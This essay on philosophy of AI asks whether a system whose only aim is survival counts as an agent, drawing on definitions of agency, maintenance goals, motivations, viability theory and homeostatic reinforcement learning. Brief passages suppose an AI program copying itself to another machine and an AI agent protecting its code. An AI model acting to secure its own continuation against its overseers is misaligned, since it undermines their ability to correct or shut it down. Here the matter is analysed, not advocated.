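# Whether an artificial system that aims only to survive is an agent

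## The definition of an agent and the problem survival poses for it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is, roughly, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them for some purpose. The term covers robots, some computer programs and, on most accounts, people and other animals. Researchers have never agreed on exactly which systems count as agents, partly because they disagree about how definite the purpose must be and in what sense it must belong to the system. Artificial life, the field that studies living things by building artificial ones, has produced many systems that have no task to perform. They move about a simulated world, eat, avoid predators and eventually die. If they have a purpose at all, it is to survive, and it is not obvious that survival is the kind of purpose that makes a system an agent.

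### A creature that forages and dies

An artificial life agent is a program or robot built to behave like a living thing in a simulated or real environment, and it can usually "die". A well-known early example comes from *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* by Ackley and Littman (1992), who wanted to know whether learning could occur when natural selection was the only feedback. Their paper left many settings unreported. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation and stated every number, so their version is easier to describe.

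The world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares containing plants, trees, walls, carnivores and the creatures. A creature has an energy level between 0 and 100 and a health level between 0 and 1. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy, so a fully fed creature that never eats again can make about 333 moves. A plant provides 100 units of energy and meat provides 50. Carnivores and walls each reduce health by 0.1. A creature that climbs a tree becomes invisible to carnivores, but it cannot travel until it climbs down. A creature dies when its energy or health reaches zero.

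At each step, the creature receives 28 numbers. One is a constant, and the rest give its energy, its health, whether it is in a tree, and how near the closest object of each type is in each of the four directions, up to four squares away. A small neural network, the action network, turns these numbers into a move north, south, east or west. Another, the evaluation network, turns the same numbers into a single score for how good the current situation is. The creature inherits the evaluation network from its parents and keeps it unchanged for life, while the action network learns, becoming more likely to repeat moves that raised the score. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo say that the evaluation network therefore defines the creature's "innate goals".

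The design contains no instruction to survive. The two researchers state an objective for the creature, the longest expected time until death, but only as part of their description of the problem. The creature's learning depends on its inherited score. An observer would still naturally say that the creature is trying to stay alive, and the puzzle is whether that description refers to anything in the creature that a definition of agency could use.

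### The definition, clause by clause

The puzzle arises most clearly from the definition that Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, of the University of Memphis, proposed in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). Software agents had become fashionable, and sceptics kept asking how they differed from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten existing definitions and found little agreement among them, so they set out to state what clear examples of agents, namely humans, most animals, some mobile robots, software agents and artificial life agents, had in common. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to some environment, senses it and keeps acting on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", in ways that affect what it will sense later.

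Whether a system counts as being in an environment depends on both the system and the environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a room without light, though it may be one in a lit room. The environment can also be very simple. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, describes a thermostat's environment with a single variable, the temperature.

Sensing and acting do little to distinguish agents from other systems. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook defined an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program qualifies. They added the requirement that nobody else should have to feed the system its input or use its output on its behalf. Franklin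 later illustrated the distinction with a hammer, which changes the world when it drives a nail but is an instrument, while the carpenter is the one who acts. He classed a payroll program as an instrument and a thermostat as an agent.

The 1996 paper also uses a payroll program as its stock example of a non-agent, but for two other reasons. The program reads employees' hours and prints cheques, which do not normally change what it reads next time. It also does not act over time, because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. Most ordinary programs fail to be agents for one or both of these reasons. The kind of task does not determine whether a program is an agent. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might well be.

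A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It repeatedly senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses later. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result, and they accepted a bacterium as an agent too. They wanted to define the broadest class of agents and expected the definition to fail in borderline cases. They said the class was probably too large to be useful without further requirements, such as learning or mobility.

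The foraging creature clearly satisfies every clause except the one about the agenda, which is open to argument. It occupies a grid, and its actions there change what it senses next, because a step alters its view and a meal alters its energy reading. It acts continually until it dies.

### What counts as an agenda

Franklin and Graesser allowed an agent's agenda to come from different sources. Humans and animals satisfy evolved drives, software agents pursue goals their designers gave them, and artificial life agents may do either. Ackley and Littman's creature combines the two, since its designers fixed the rules of energy and death while evolution set the weights of its evaluation network.

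The conference proceedings version of *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* includes an explanation that the web version lacks. Franklin and Graesser leave the word "autonomous" out of the body of their definition of autonomous agents because acting in pursuit of one's own agenda is already acting autonomously. To show how little this requires, they imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George tells him. He consults George, then obeys. Both steps come from his drive, so they count him as pursuing his own agenda, though they place him on the fuzzy boundary of the concept. On this reading, "own" means roughly that the drive operates inside the system and moves it to act, regardless of where the drive came from or whom it benefits.

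The printed version also has a section on how to describe an agent, which includes describing its drives. Drives are the basic motivators, which evolution supplies in organisms and designers supply in machines, and particular goals serve them. Some agents represent their drives explicitly, and one of Franklin and Graesser's two examples is the Ackley–Littman creatures. In other agents, an observer has to infer the drives from how the parts interact.

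A year later Franklin came closest to explaining what the agenda is. He described an agent's motivations as a set of trees. At the root of each tree is a drive, such as that of Sumpy, a file-maintenance program, to compress files when they need it. High-level goals branch off from the drive, and subgoals branch off from those. The tips of the branches make up the agenda. Franklin took a goal to be a description of a specific state of the environment that the agent desires. He got this notion from Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, two computer scientists who had proposed a formal framework for agency.

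This picture suggests that survival might be a drive at the root, while the agenda consists of more specific goals, such as reaching a certain plant or escaping a certain carnivore. The foraging creature fits this picture only loosely, because it has no mechanism for forming subgoals. It has a score and tends to repeat whatever raised it. Franklin's simplest example, a thermostat, has one drive, which is to keep the temperature within a range. No goals branch off from that drive, so it would have to serve as the agenda too.

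Franklin and Graesser explained where agendas come from and, in part, how they are organised, but they never defined "agenda" or said how definite one must be. Neither version of the 1996 paper names survival as something an agent might pursue. The closest they come is the remark that an artificial life agent often runs "until it's eaten or otherwise dies", which describes how such an agent stops.

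### Stricter definitions

Two of the definitions that Franklin and Graesser reviewed would, read literally, make survival harder to accept as an agent's goal. One is from Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, whose *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995) required autonomous agents to realise "a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". An evolved creature fits this badly, because its makers designed a world in which some creatures die sooner than others, and it is disputable whether that counts as designing a creature for survival. Franklin and Graesser thought Maes had added something crucial by including goals, but they doubted that her wording clearly ruled out the payroll program.

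Maes was less strict than her 1995 definition suggests. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) lists several forms that an agent's goals can take: particular end states, a reward to maximise, or internal needs that the agent must keep within "viability zones". Keeping an energy level above zero is a need of this last kind. Her position therefore allows for goals very like survival, and the 1995 definition is strict only in its appeal to design.

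The other definition comes from *KidSim* (1994), in which Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, three researchers at Apple, described a kit for children to build simulated worlds and characters, such as a monkey that jumps over rocks. They defined an agent as a persistent software entity "dedicated to a specific purpose". They used "specific purpose" to distinguish agents from large applications with many functions and were not addressing vague goals. The definition therefore does not necessarily exclude survival, even though survival seems too broad to be a specific purpose, since in the grid world it includes feeding, hiding and avoiding walls. In explaining "persistent", they also wrote that agents have "their own agendas", a phrase that reappears in Franklin and Graesser's definition two years later.

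Franklin and Graesser suspected that a special purpose was not essential to agency, and their definition requires neither a special purpose nor a designer's intention. A creature that only survives can therefore at least be a candidate for agency.

### Where survival comes in

Paul Baxter (2009) explicitly claimed that survival can serve as an agent's agenda in *Agents or Programs*, a blog post about Franklin and Graesser's 1996 paper. Discussing the last phrase of their definition, he wrote that the agenda need not be a single task to fulfil, "or even a particularly well-defined one", and gave "the artificial life goal of 'survival'" in brackets as an example. Because the remark appears in a summary of the paper, a reader could easily mistake it for Franklin and Graesser's view, but it is Baxter's own interpretation, and he gives no argument for it.

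The gloss is reasonable, since the definition does not require a precise agenda and Franklin and Graesser counted artificial life agents among their examples. But the simple cases they admitted support it less than one might expect. A thermostat is very simple, yet its agenda of keeping the temperature within a set range is about as well defined as an agenda can be, so counting it as an agent does not show that a system with a very loose aim can be one. Franklin and Graesser did not say what the bacterium's agenda was, though survival would be the obvious candidate.

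Baxter's aside runs together several doubts, and an answer to one of them leaves the others open.

Survival may be too vague to be a goal. "Stay alive" does not specify a state to bring about, a point at which the task is complete, or what counts as the same creature continuing to exist. One response is to deny that survival is a goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, treats fuel and maintenance as conditions that a self-driving car needs in order to pursue goals and must restore when they fail.

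Survival may also be too common. A rock lasts for millions of years, but nobody thinks it is trying to. The same problem arises in the simulation. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials, each capped at 2,000 steps, with creatures that moved at random, and the populations lasted 864 steps on average. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted about 1,075 steps, while those that evolved but could not learn lasted only 837. How long something survives is evidently a poor guide to whether it is trying to survive.

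It is also unclear whose goal survival is. Kevin Kelly, in *Out of Control*, reports Ackley's remark that he had been looking for the least informative teacher possible and believed he had found it in death. Selection removes the creatures that fail to feed themselves, whether or not any creature aims to stay alive. Survival may therefore be only the criterion for selection, while the creature itself is merely disposed to eat nearby plants. Or the goal may belong to the programmer, who decided that energy would run out. The question does not arise for commercial "agentic AI", which, as *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) observes, openly serves a purpose that matters to someone else. On the enactive view, a system has goals of its own only if they arise from the activity by which it keeps itself in existence, and few simulated creatures would meet that condition.

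Finally, even if survival is a definite goal, actively pursued and the creature's own, it may not be enough for agency. Current writers disagree about this. *OpenLife* (2026) holds that life-like autonomy consists in acting towards one's own continued existence, whereas *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that a system can maintain itself in a goal-directed way without being an agent in the strong sense. Franklin and Graesser's definition counts even a thermostat as an agent, so it would also count a creature whose agenda is survival. Anyone who thinks a thermostat shouldn't count will want a reason to think that the creature is a better case.

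## Decide whether an agenda has to be well defined

Baxter's claim that an agenda need not be well defined is hard to assess without knowing what would make one ill-defined. Calling "stay alive" ill-defined could mean several things. The goal has no end state, so nothing a creature does can complete it. It may be more a general concern, like greed, than a state of the world. It may leave open which states satisfy it, since it is unclear, for example, whether an organism frozen for a century has survived. Or it may be so loose that nothing would count as failing at it, which is the only one of these faults that would clearly make it unfit to be an agenda.

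### Starting inside the target

Research on problem-solving programs usually treated a goal as a state to be reached. In *The Knowledge Level*, Allen Newell (1981), a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the standard definition of a goal as "a body of knowledge of a state of affairs in the environment". It differs from the agent's other knowledge in that the agent strives to make it true. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, formalized this idea while asking why people regard a dog as autonomous but not a chess computer.

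Their version starts from the set of all states a system could be in. A goal is a pair consisting of the system's current state and a set of final states that doesn't include it. The system tries to reach one of the final states, and the goal ends when it does. A chess program fits this definition well, because its final states are the positions in which it has won, and it starts in none of them.

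Survival doesn't fit the definition. Its final states would be the viable states, those in which the system still exists and functions. Ackley and Littman's foraging creature is in one of these from its first step, because its energy and health are both above zero, so the pair that would represent its goal breaks the rule that the current state can't be a final state. Taken literally, the definition allows only a dead creature to have survival as a goal, and a dead creature can't do anything.

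Covrigaru and Lindsay acknowledged that their definition leaves out "an important class of goals", in which the system is already in a final state and has to stay within the set of final states. They added the rule that excludes these goals. Newell required only that a goal describe a state of affairs, and his wording allows that state to be the present one. He also allowed an agent to have goals about itself as a physical system, and general goals, such as minimising effort, that help it choose between actions that would serve its more specific goals equally well.

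### Clean dishes

To fix the problem, Covrigaru and Lindsay recognised another type of goal, which they explained with two examples about washing dishes. In one, a mother asks her son Mark to do the dishes in the sink. In the other, a butler tells a new maid to make sure there are always clean dishes in the kitchen cabinets. Mark's goal ends when he has washed everything in the sink, but the maid's never ends because people keep using the dishes. They called Mark's goal achievable and the maid's homeostatic.

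We can understand a homeostatic goal as a source of achievable goals. Each time the clean dishes run out, the maid acquires a new goal, to wash the dirty ones, which fits the original definition because she starts outside its final states. This analysis works for the maid because she can refill an empty cabinet, but it fails for survival because a creature that has left the viable states can't return to them.

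Covrigaru and Lindsay recognized that some systems must never leave the final states and must monitor themselves continuously. They suggested marking some states as borderline, so that the system would act when it reached one, while it was still safe. They called this "only a patch". They thought the underlying problem was that living things change continuously, while the definition divides their existence into separate states. They did not pursue the problem further because their argument relied only on the observation that systems that seem autonomous commonly have homeostatic goals.

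Later research on programming agents avoided the problem by defining goals over whole sequences of states. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) defines a goal as a mental attitude representing the "preferred progressions" of a system, which the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about. A progression is a sequence of states and the steps between them. An agent with an achievement goal prefers progressions in which some condition eventually holds, while an agent with a maintenance goal, which Covrigaru and Lindsay called a homeostatic goal, prefers progressions in which the condition always holds. A creature that is alive now meets the condition but has not yet satisfied the goal, because the goal also covers every later state.

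Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also gave a formula for goals that an agent pursues by restoring a condition only after it fails. The formula requires that whenever the condition fails, the condition eventually holds again. This suits the maid fairly well, although it sets no deadline for the washing-up. It would be a poor account of survival, because a creature that died and later revived would satisfy it.

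Engineers now program goals of this kind routinely. *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) simulated a Mars rover that had to visit squares on a 20 by 20 grid. Each move used one unit of power, the battery held 40 units, and the rover could recharge only at a depot in the centre. A rover with a flat battery cannot drive to the depot, so here too the failure has to be prevented rather than repaired afterwards.

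Wu and colleagues described two ways of handling this. If the program cannot predict how much power its plans will use, the designer gives it a cautious condition, such as keeping the battery above 20 units. That is roughly the number of moves from the farthest corner back to the depot, so a rover that reaches the limit can still get home. This condition is in effect a borderline state of the sort that Covrigaru and Lindsay proposed. If the program can predict its power use, it compares the remaining charge with the number of moves needed to return, and recharges in time. All the rovers completed their visits. Under both scheduling methods that Wu and colleagues compared, the rovers that predicted the shortage used less power on average than those that waited for the fixed limit.

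A goal can therefore lack an end state and still be precise enough to program. It can also determine when the system should act and when to do nothing. The rover, for example, waits if it has no places left to visit and its battery condition holds.

### Which goals make a system seem autonomous

Covrigaru and Lindsay went further than admitting homeostatic goals. They thought that having some was part of what makes a system seem autonomous. They compared five pairs of goal types and judged which of them mattered:

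| Contrasting types of goal | Relevant to autonomy? | Type found in autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in or acquired | No | |
| Endogenous or exogenous | No | |
| Single or multiple | Yes | Multiple |
| Subgoals or top-level goals | Yes | Top-level |
| Achievable or homeostatic | Yes | Homeostatic |

A built-in goal is present when the system starts running, while an acquired goal appears later. The system's own mechanisms create an endogenous goal, while an exogenous goal comes from outside. Covrigaru and Lindsay argued that autonomy depends on whether a system can choose among several independent goals, whatever their origin, although people often say that autonomous beings set their own goals. The operating system UNIX acquires a new goal whenever a user starts a process, but few people would call it autonomous. A program that generated goals at random would create them itself,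 but that would not make it autonomous either. Someone who decides between watching television and going to the cinema decides autonomously even if both goals already existed. A chess program has no such choice because it can only play chess.

The entry for homeostatic goals should count for less than its place in the table suggests. Covrigaru and Lindsay thought that autonomy was a matter of degree and depended on how an observer describes a system. They listed ten properties that they thought make a system seem more autonomous, including robustness, selective attention and having some homeostatic goals. They relied on intuitions about dogs, worms and chess machines and did not test whether other people shared them. Their argument concerns why a self-maintaining system looks autonomous and does not show that such a system is autonomous.

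They also said that homeostatic goals keep the system going so that it can pursue its achievable goals, which they described as "the real job the system is doing". If that is right, survival is a legitimate goal, but a system that aims only to survive maintains itself without having a job for that maintenance to support.

### Goals and motivations

A maintenance goal still needs a condition that someone can describe. In the grid world, the condition is simply that energy and health stay above zero. For most living things, the condition is much harder to describe, and self-preservation may be better understood as a general concern that leads to different goals at different times. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, from whom Franklin took his notion of a goal, developed a framework that accommodates such concerns.

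In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) defined objects, agents and autonomous agents using Z, a notation based on set theory for specifying software. An object has attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a describable state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, which they defined as "any desire or preference that can lead to the generation and adoption of goals".

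It takes very little to be an agent in this framework. An unused coffee cup is only an object, but it becomes an agent when somebody stores coffee in it, because it then serves that person's goal. A rock becomes an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Franklin, by contrast, classed a hammer as an instrument. His and Graesser's autonomous agents correspond more closely to the framework's top tier. Luck and d'Inverno had already described a motivated agent as one that "pursues its own agenda" the year before Franklin and Graesser published their definition.

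Luck and d'Inverno use motivations to stop a regress. The cup gets its goal from the person drinking the coffee, but if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own. Their example of a motivation is greed. Greed doesn't specify a state of affairs to achieve, but it may give someone a reason to adopt a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

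On this account, a motivation can be valid without being a describable state of the world, and having such motivations distinguishes an autonomous agent from a cup.

### The robot that stops before it overheats

Luck and d'Inverno imagined a robot that works on a car production line and has three motivations. Achievement means fitting tyres to cars, hunger means maintaining its power levels, and self-preservation means avoiding breakdowns.

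In normal operation, the robot generates the goal of attaching a tyre to the next car and works through a series of subgoals. If its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging its batteries. If it has worked so long that it risks overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing for a suitable period. Luck and d'Inverno counted the robot as autonomous because it generates this goal in response to its own condition, without being told to pause.

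Pausing is a definite goal that can be completed, whereas self-preservation is never finished and might produce a different goal on another day. Like one of Franklin's drives, self-preservation can guide behaviour without specifying a state to reach.

However, the example blurs the distinction it is supposed to illustrate. Greed may not describe any state of the world, but maintaining power levels does. The robot's hunger is hard to tell apart from the rover's goal of keeping its battery above 20 units, and avoiding breakdowns also looks like a condition to keep true. The regress argument shows that some goals must come from a source that was not itself adopted from another agent, but a built-in maintenance goal could be that source. Autonomy in Luck and d'Inverno's sense requires something that generates goals, but it has yet to be shown that this source must be loosely defined.

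### Whether a loose motivation explains anything

A sceptic can also object that a motivation explains nothing unless it generates definite goals. If the robot pauses, an observer can attribute this to self-preservation, and if it carries on until its motor burns out, the observer can conclude that its motivation to achieve was stronger. Since the two motivations fit either outcome, they don't explain why the robot did one thing rather than the other.

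Newell had a similar worry about theories of rational choice. A formal system can always determine what an agent will do if it gives the agent a complete set of preferences over every combination of states. He thought that this "abandons the enterprise", because the preferences then determine the actions directly, and the agent's knowledge of how to reach its goals plays no part.

Luck and d'Inverno's formal definitions partly support the sceptic. They require an autonomous agent to have at least one goal as well as at least one motivation, so a system with a desire to survive but no goals would not even be an agent. But Luck and d'Inverno acknowledged that their 1995 paper did not explain how motivations generate goals.

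Luck and d'Inverno filled this gap in a later paper, *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (1998), which gives each motivation a numerical strength that may be fixed or variable. Hunger, for example, increases when the agent goes without food and decreases when it eats. The agent also has a store of possible goals, which must concern "limited and well-defined" aspects of the world. A function uses the agent's present motivations and goals to score each set of goals the agent might adopt by how far achieving them would satisfy its motivations. The agent adopts the set with the highest score. It drops goals by a similar procedure.

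This would answer the sceptic in the case of the tyre-fitting robot. A designer could give self-preservation more weight as the robot's motor got hotter. While the motor was cool, fitting the next tyre would have the highest value, but above some temperature pausing would have a higher one. An observer who knew the numbers could predict when the robot would stop and then check. Someone who credited the robot only with the goal of fitting tyres could not have predicted that it would respond differently to two identical cars because its own condition had changed.

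The answer works by defining the motivation much more precisely. Self-preservation still has no final state, but it now has a strength, a list of goals it can lead to and a rule for choosing among them. Luck and d'Inverno's general scheme doesn't set the numbers, so whoever builds the agent has to choose them, and the quality of the explanation depends on that choice.

A system's motivations need not be a separate component. *Motivations for MADbot* (2006) presents an architecture in which a Mars rover generates goals as its motivations change. It describes two ways to build this, either keeping the motivations separate from the planning program or leaving them implicit in that program's model of the rover's world. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by Barandiaran and Rama, also explains goals without using a stored list of them. It treats goals as temporary patterns that an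 organism's activity tends towards, linked as means and ends to the maintenance of the whole.

This helps with Ackley and Littman's creature. Its inherited evaluation network works somewhat like a motivation, because it rates some situations above others without specifying one to reach. Luck and d'Inverno allowed a goal to be implicit in a system's design. If the creature has learned to head for plants when its energy is low, an observer can reasonably say that it has the goal of reaching a plant, and can test this by moving the plant.

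### Vague boundaries and goals that cannot fail

The butler's instruction is also vague about how many clean dishes there must be and whether a chipped cup counts. The maid can follow it anyway, because a full cabinet is clearly a success and an empty one a failure. Survival usually has both clear and unclear cases too. It may be unclear whether a frozen organism has survived, but one that a predator has eaten clearly has not. The grid world has no unclear cases, since its rules fix exactly when a creature dies.

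Vague boundaries cause more trouble when an agent has to choose between actions that fall on them. Suppose a program can copy itself to another computer if it deletes the original. Whether it would survive this depends on what counts as the same program. Until something settles that, the goal of survival gives the program no reason to prefer either course. The goal may still give it reason to avoid a power cut that would destroy every copy, so an aim can guide action in some situations even if it is indeterminate in others.

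A goal that an agent cannot fail to achieve gives it no guidance. Suppose "survival" meant continuing to exist in some form, even as scattered remains. Under Newell's principles of rational action, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to its goal, and if several actions will, it selects all of them as equally acceptable. Every action would lead to survival in this sense, so the agent would select every action it could take.

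Adding a second goal to the goal of continuing in some form would not help. Newell held that an agent with two goals should prefer the actions that serve both. If a creature aims to reach a plant and to continue in some form, the actions that serve both goals are the ones that lead to the plant. Removing the goal of continuing would not change what the creature does, and a system with only that goal would have no agenda.

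Franklin and Graesser describe an agent who does whatever George tells him. Once George has spoken, even this agent's drive favours obeying over disobeying. "Stay alive" is less open than "do what George says". Other things being equal, a hungry creature that walks away from the only plant within reach does worse at staying alive than one that eats it.

However, the possibility of failure is only a minimum requirement, since a rock can be crushed without having tried to stay whole.

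## State precisely what survival requires

The word "survive" does not specify when a creature has failed to survive. Somebody has to decide what must continue, how long it must continue, and how to rank actions whose results are uncertain. Those three decisions make the goal as exact as checkmate, but different decisions produce different goals, and two of these goals can require opposite actions in the same situation.

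### What has to continue

Consider a robot that runs a learning program. At least four things could count as its survival. Its body survives as long as that particular machine stays intact. Its code survives as long as a copy of the program exists somewhere, running or not. Its pattern, meaning the organised activity that the program produces, survives as long as the activity carries on, whatever the hardware. Its lineage survives as long as the robot or some descendant of it still works. Three events are enough to separate them:

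| What must continue | The program moves to a new robot and the old one goes for scrap | The robot goes into storage, switched off for good | The robot builds a modified successor and then falls apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Code | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Pattern | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Lineage | Survives | Fails | Survives |

The four rows describe different goals, so a designer who asks only for a robot that survives has not said which one it should have. Anyone who describes an AI agent as protecting its code has chosen the goal in the second row.

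Each row needs more detail before a programmer could use it. If the code of Ackley and Littman's foraging creature includes the network that learns, the creature stops surviving whenever it learns something, but if the code is only what it inherited, the creature survives even when it loses everything it has learned. For the body, the programmer would need to know how many parts an owner can replace before the machine is a different one.

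Writers can easily switch from one row to another without noticing. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo stated an objective about the lifetime of a single creature but reported the survival times of whole populations, which can outlast every creature that was in them at the start.

### Identities that a thing owns

Some philosophers think that for certain systems nobody has to choose, because the system itself determines what it is. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), made this a requirement for being an agent at all. Their individuality condition is that a system must define its own identity and, by doing so, distinguish itself from its surroundings. (Their definition has two further conditions, which concern whether the system drives its interactions and whether it follows norms of its own.)

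Barandiaran and colleagues started from the observation that people can draw the boundary of a system almost anywhere. Somebody may find it useful to group a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp as a "workplace", but no process holds them together or separates them from the rest of the office. Gravity does hold the planets together, yet what belongs to the planetary system is still partly a matter of convention. The researchers thought that people usually call a robot an agent on similar grounds, namely that its parts are bolted together and the whole does something that an observer or designer finds useful.

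They took their main argument from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote in 1968 that "to the artifact the identity is accorded". A clock that has been repaired many times is still the same clock because its owners remember it and treat it as the same. But the owners can do this only if they have continuing identities themselves. If those identities also depended on somebody else's memory, the explanation would never end. So some identities must be, in Jonas's words, "owned by, not loaned to" their subjects, and he thought living things had such identities.

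A cell shows what it might mean to own an identity. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules that take part in them and the membrane that keeps those molecules together. The cell therefore has an edge whether or not anyone observes it, whereas a gas in a bottle has only the edge that the bottle imposes. Of the four things in the table, the pattern is closest to what continues in a cell, because the cell keeps replacing its material. But this pattern is special because it helps make the material that carries it. A complete description of the cell on a disk would not be a cell, and most programs do nothing to make the hardware they run on.

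Jonas's regress shows that not every identity can be on loan, but it does not show that every agent must have its own, because the chain can stop at a human designer who does. An identity on loan can also be exact. For example, the programmers' rules determine exactly when a creature in the grid world ceases to exist. So the individuality condition is not needed to say what survival requires of a simulated creature, although it may be needed to explain why survival should matter to the creature rather than to its programmers.

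### Variables that must stay within limits

The standard way to define a body's survival precisely comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he used the term "essential variables" for the quantities most closely tied to an organism's survival, such as body temperature or blood sugar. The organism survives as long as all of them stay within their limits. On Ashby's account, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables within those limits.

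This definition describes survival as staying within a region in a space of measurements, without reference to what the organism wants. The grid world has two essential variables, energy and health, each with a lower limit of zero. Whether the creature is in a tree affects its safety, but this is not an essential variable because neither being in a tree nor being out of one amounts to death.

Real organisms are harder to describe in this way. Researchers have to find out which variables matter and where their limits lie, and the limit for one variable can depend on another variable or on how long the organism has been close to that limit. Knowing all this exactly still leaves a difficulty, because an organism can be within all its limits and have no way of staying there.

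### Alive but already lost

Suppose a creature uses one unit of energy at every step, whether it moves or not, and dies as soon as its energy reaches zero. Food that never runs out lies *d* steps away and refills the creature completely. If the creature sets out with energy *e*, it has *e* − *d* left on arrival, so it can save itself only if *e* is greater than *d*. With energy 3 and food 5 steps away, it dies two steps short. Until then it is alive and its one essential variable, energy, is within limits, but nothing it does can save it.

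The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a general theory of such cases in *Viability Theory* (1991). His term "viability kernel" refers to the set of states from which some course of action keeps a system within its limits forever. In the example, the kernel consists of all states in which *e* is greater than *d*, because a creature that reaches the food can stay beside it. The state with energy 3 and distance 5 is viable at present but outside the kernel.

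A program can find the kernel by elimination. It starts with all the states in which the creature is alive and discards those from which every action leads to death at the next step, which here are the states with energy 1 and food at least one step away. Then it discards the states from which every action leads either to death or to a state it has already discarded, such as energy 2 with food two steps away. It repeats this until it can discard no more states. The round in which a state is discarded equals the number of steps the creature has left to live, so energy 3 with food five steps away goes in the third round.

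The kernel also shows when survival requires action. A creature with energy 50 and food five steps away can wander without harming its chances of survival. A creature with energy 6 must set off at once, because waiting one step would leave it with energy 5 and food still five steps away. The edge of the kernel therefore gives a general rule for choosing the borderline states that Covrigaru and Lindsay proposed. Some of Wu and colleagues' rovers could predict their power use, and these applied much the same rule.

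However, a state is in the kernel if survival is possible from it, whether or not the creature knows how to survive. A creature in the grid world with plenty of energy and a plant six squares away, just out of sight, may be in the kernel and still starve because it walks the wrong way.

Surviving for ever is also a demanding standard. Suppose each of two plants regrows only while the creature is eating the other, so the creature must keep walking between them. If a full creature holds 10 units of energy and the plants are 8 steps apart, it can go on indefinitely. If they are 12 steps apart, it always starves on the way, so the kernel is empty. The goal of surviving for ever then gives the creature no reason to eat the plant in front of it, since it will die either way, but the goal of surviving for the next ten steps might. Similarly, the creature with energy 3 and food five steps away can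 survive for two more steps, even though it can't survive for ever.

### When survival is a gamble

The examples so far involve no chance. Once predators or accidents are possible, a creature may have no course of action that is certain to keep it alive, so it has to choose between risks.

A hypothetical creature lives in a valley where a predator has a 1% chance of killing it at each step. Under policy A, it stays there. Under policy B, it spends the first step crossing a river, with a 20% chance of drowning, and then lives on the far bank, where its risk of death is 0.1% at each step. The chance of surviving *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ under policy A and 0.8 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ under policy B.

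| Measure of survival | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 10 steps | 90.4% | 79.3% |
| Chance of surviving 24 steps | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Chance of surviving 25 steps | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Chance of surviving 100 steps | 36.6% | 72.5% |
| Expected lifetime, counting the fatal step | 100 steps | 801 steps |
| Chance of surviving for ever | 0 | 0 |

Policy A is better for any period up to 24 steps, and policy B is better for any longer one. A's constant risk of 1% per step gives an expected lifetime of 100 steps. B's expected lifetime is about eight times as long, because it gives one certain step and then an 80% chance of a further 1,000 on average. The chance of surviving for ever, the nearest equivalent of Aubin's standard, is zero under both policies, because any constant risk eventually kills the creature.

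The length of the period also matters in another way. A creature might consider only the next 24 steps, however long it has already lived. If the river stays equally dangerous, this creature will at every step decide not to cross, and can expect to live for 100 steps in all. A creature that planned for its next 25 steps would cross at once.

A designer can give later steps less weight instead of using a cut-off. If each step of life counts for 10% less than the one before, staying in the valley is better, but if it counts for 1% less, crossing is. The switch comes at about 3.6%. No single one of these measures is the correct reading of "stay alive", so a designer can use any of them.

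### Turning needs into rewards

Designers of some reinforcement learning agents make such choices explicitly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Normally the designer decides what earns a reward, but in homeostatic reinforcement learning the reward comes from changes in the agent's internal state. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) gave a definition that later work still uses.

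They described the internal state at time *t* as a list of numbers, *H*ₜ = (*h*₁,ₜ, …, *h*_N,ₜ), which might stand for temperature, glucose and so on. Each number has an ideal value, its set point *hᵢ*\*. The agent's drive measures how far its state is from the set points:

$$D(H_t)=\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\right)^{1/m}$$

If an event such as a meal changes the internal state by *K*ₜ, the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

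$$r(H_t,K_t)=D(H_t)-D(H_t+K_t)$$

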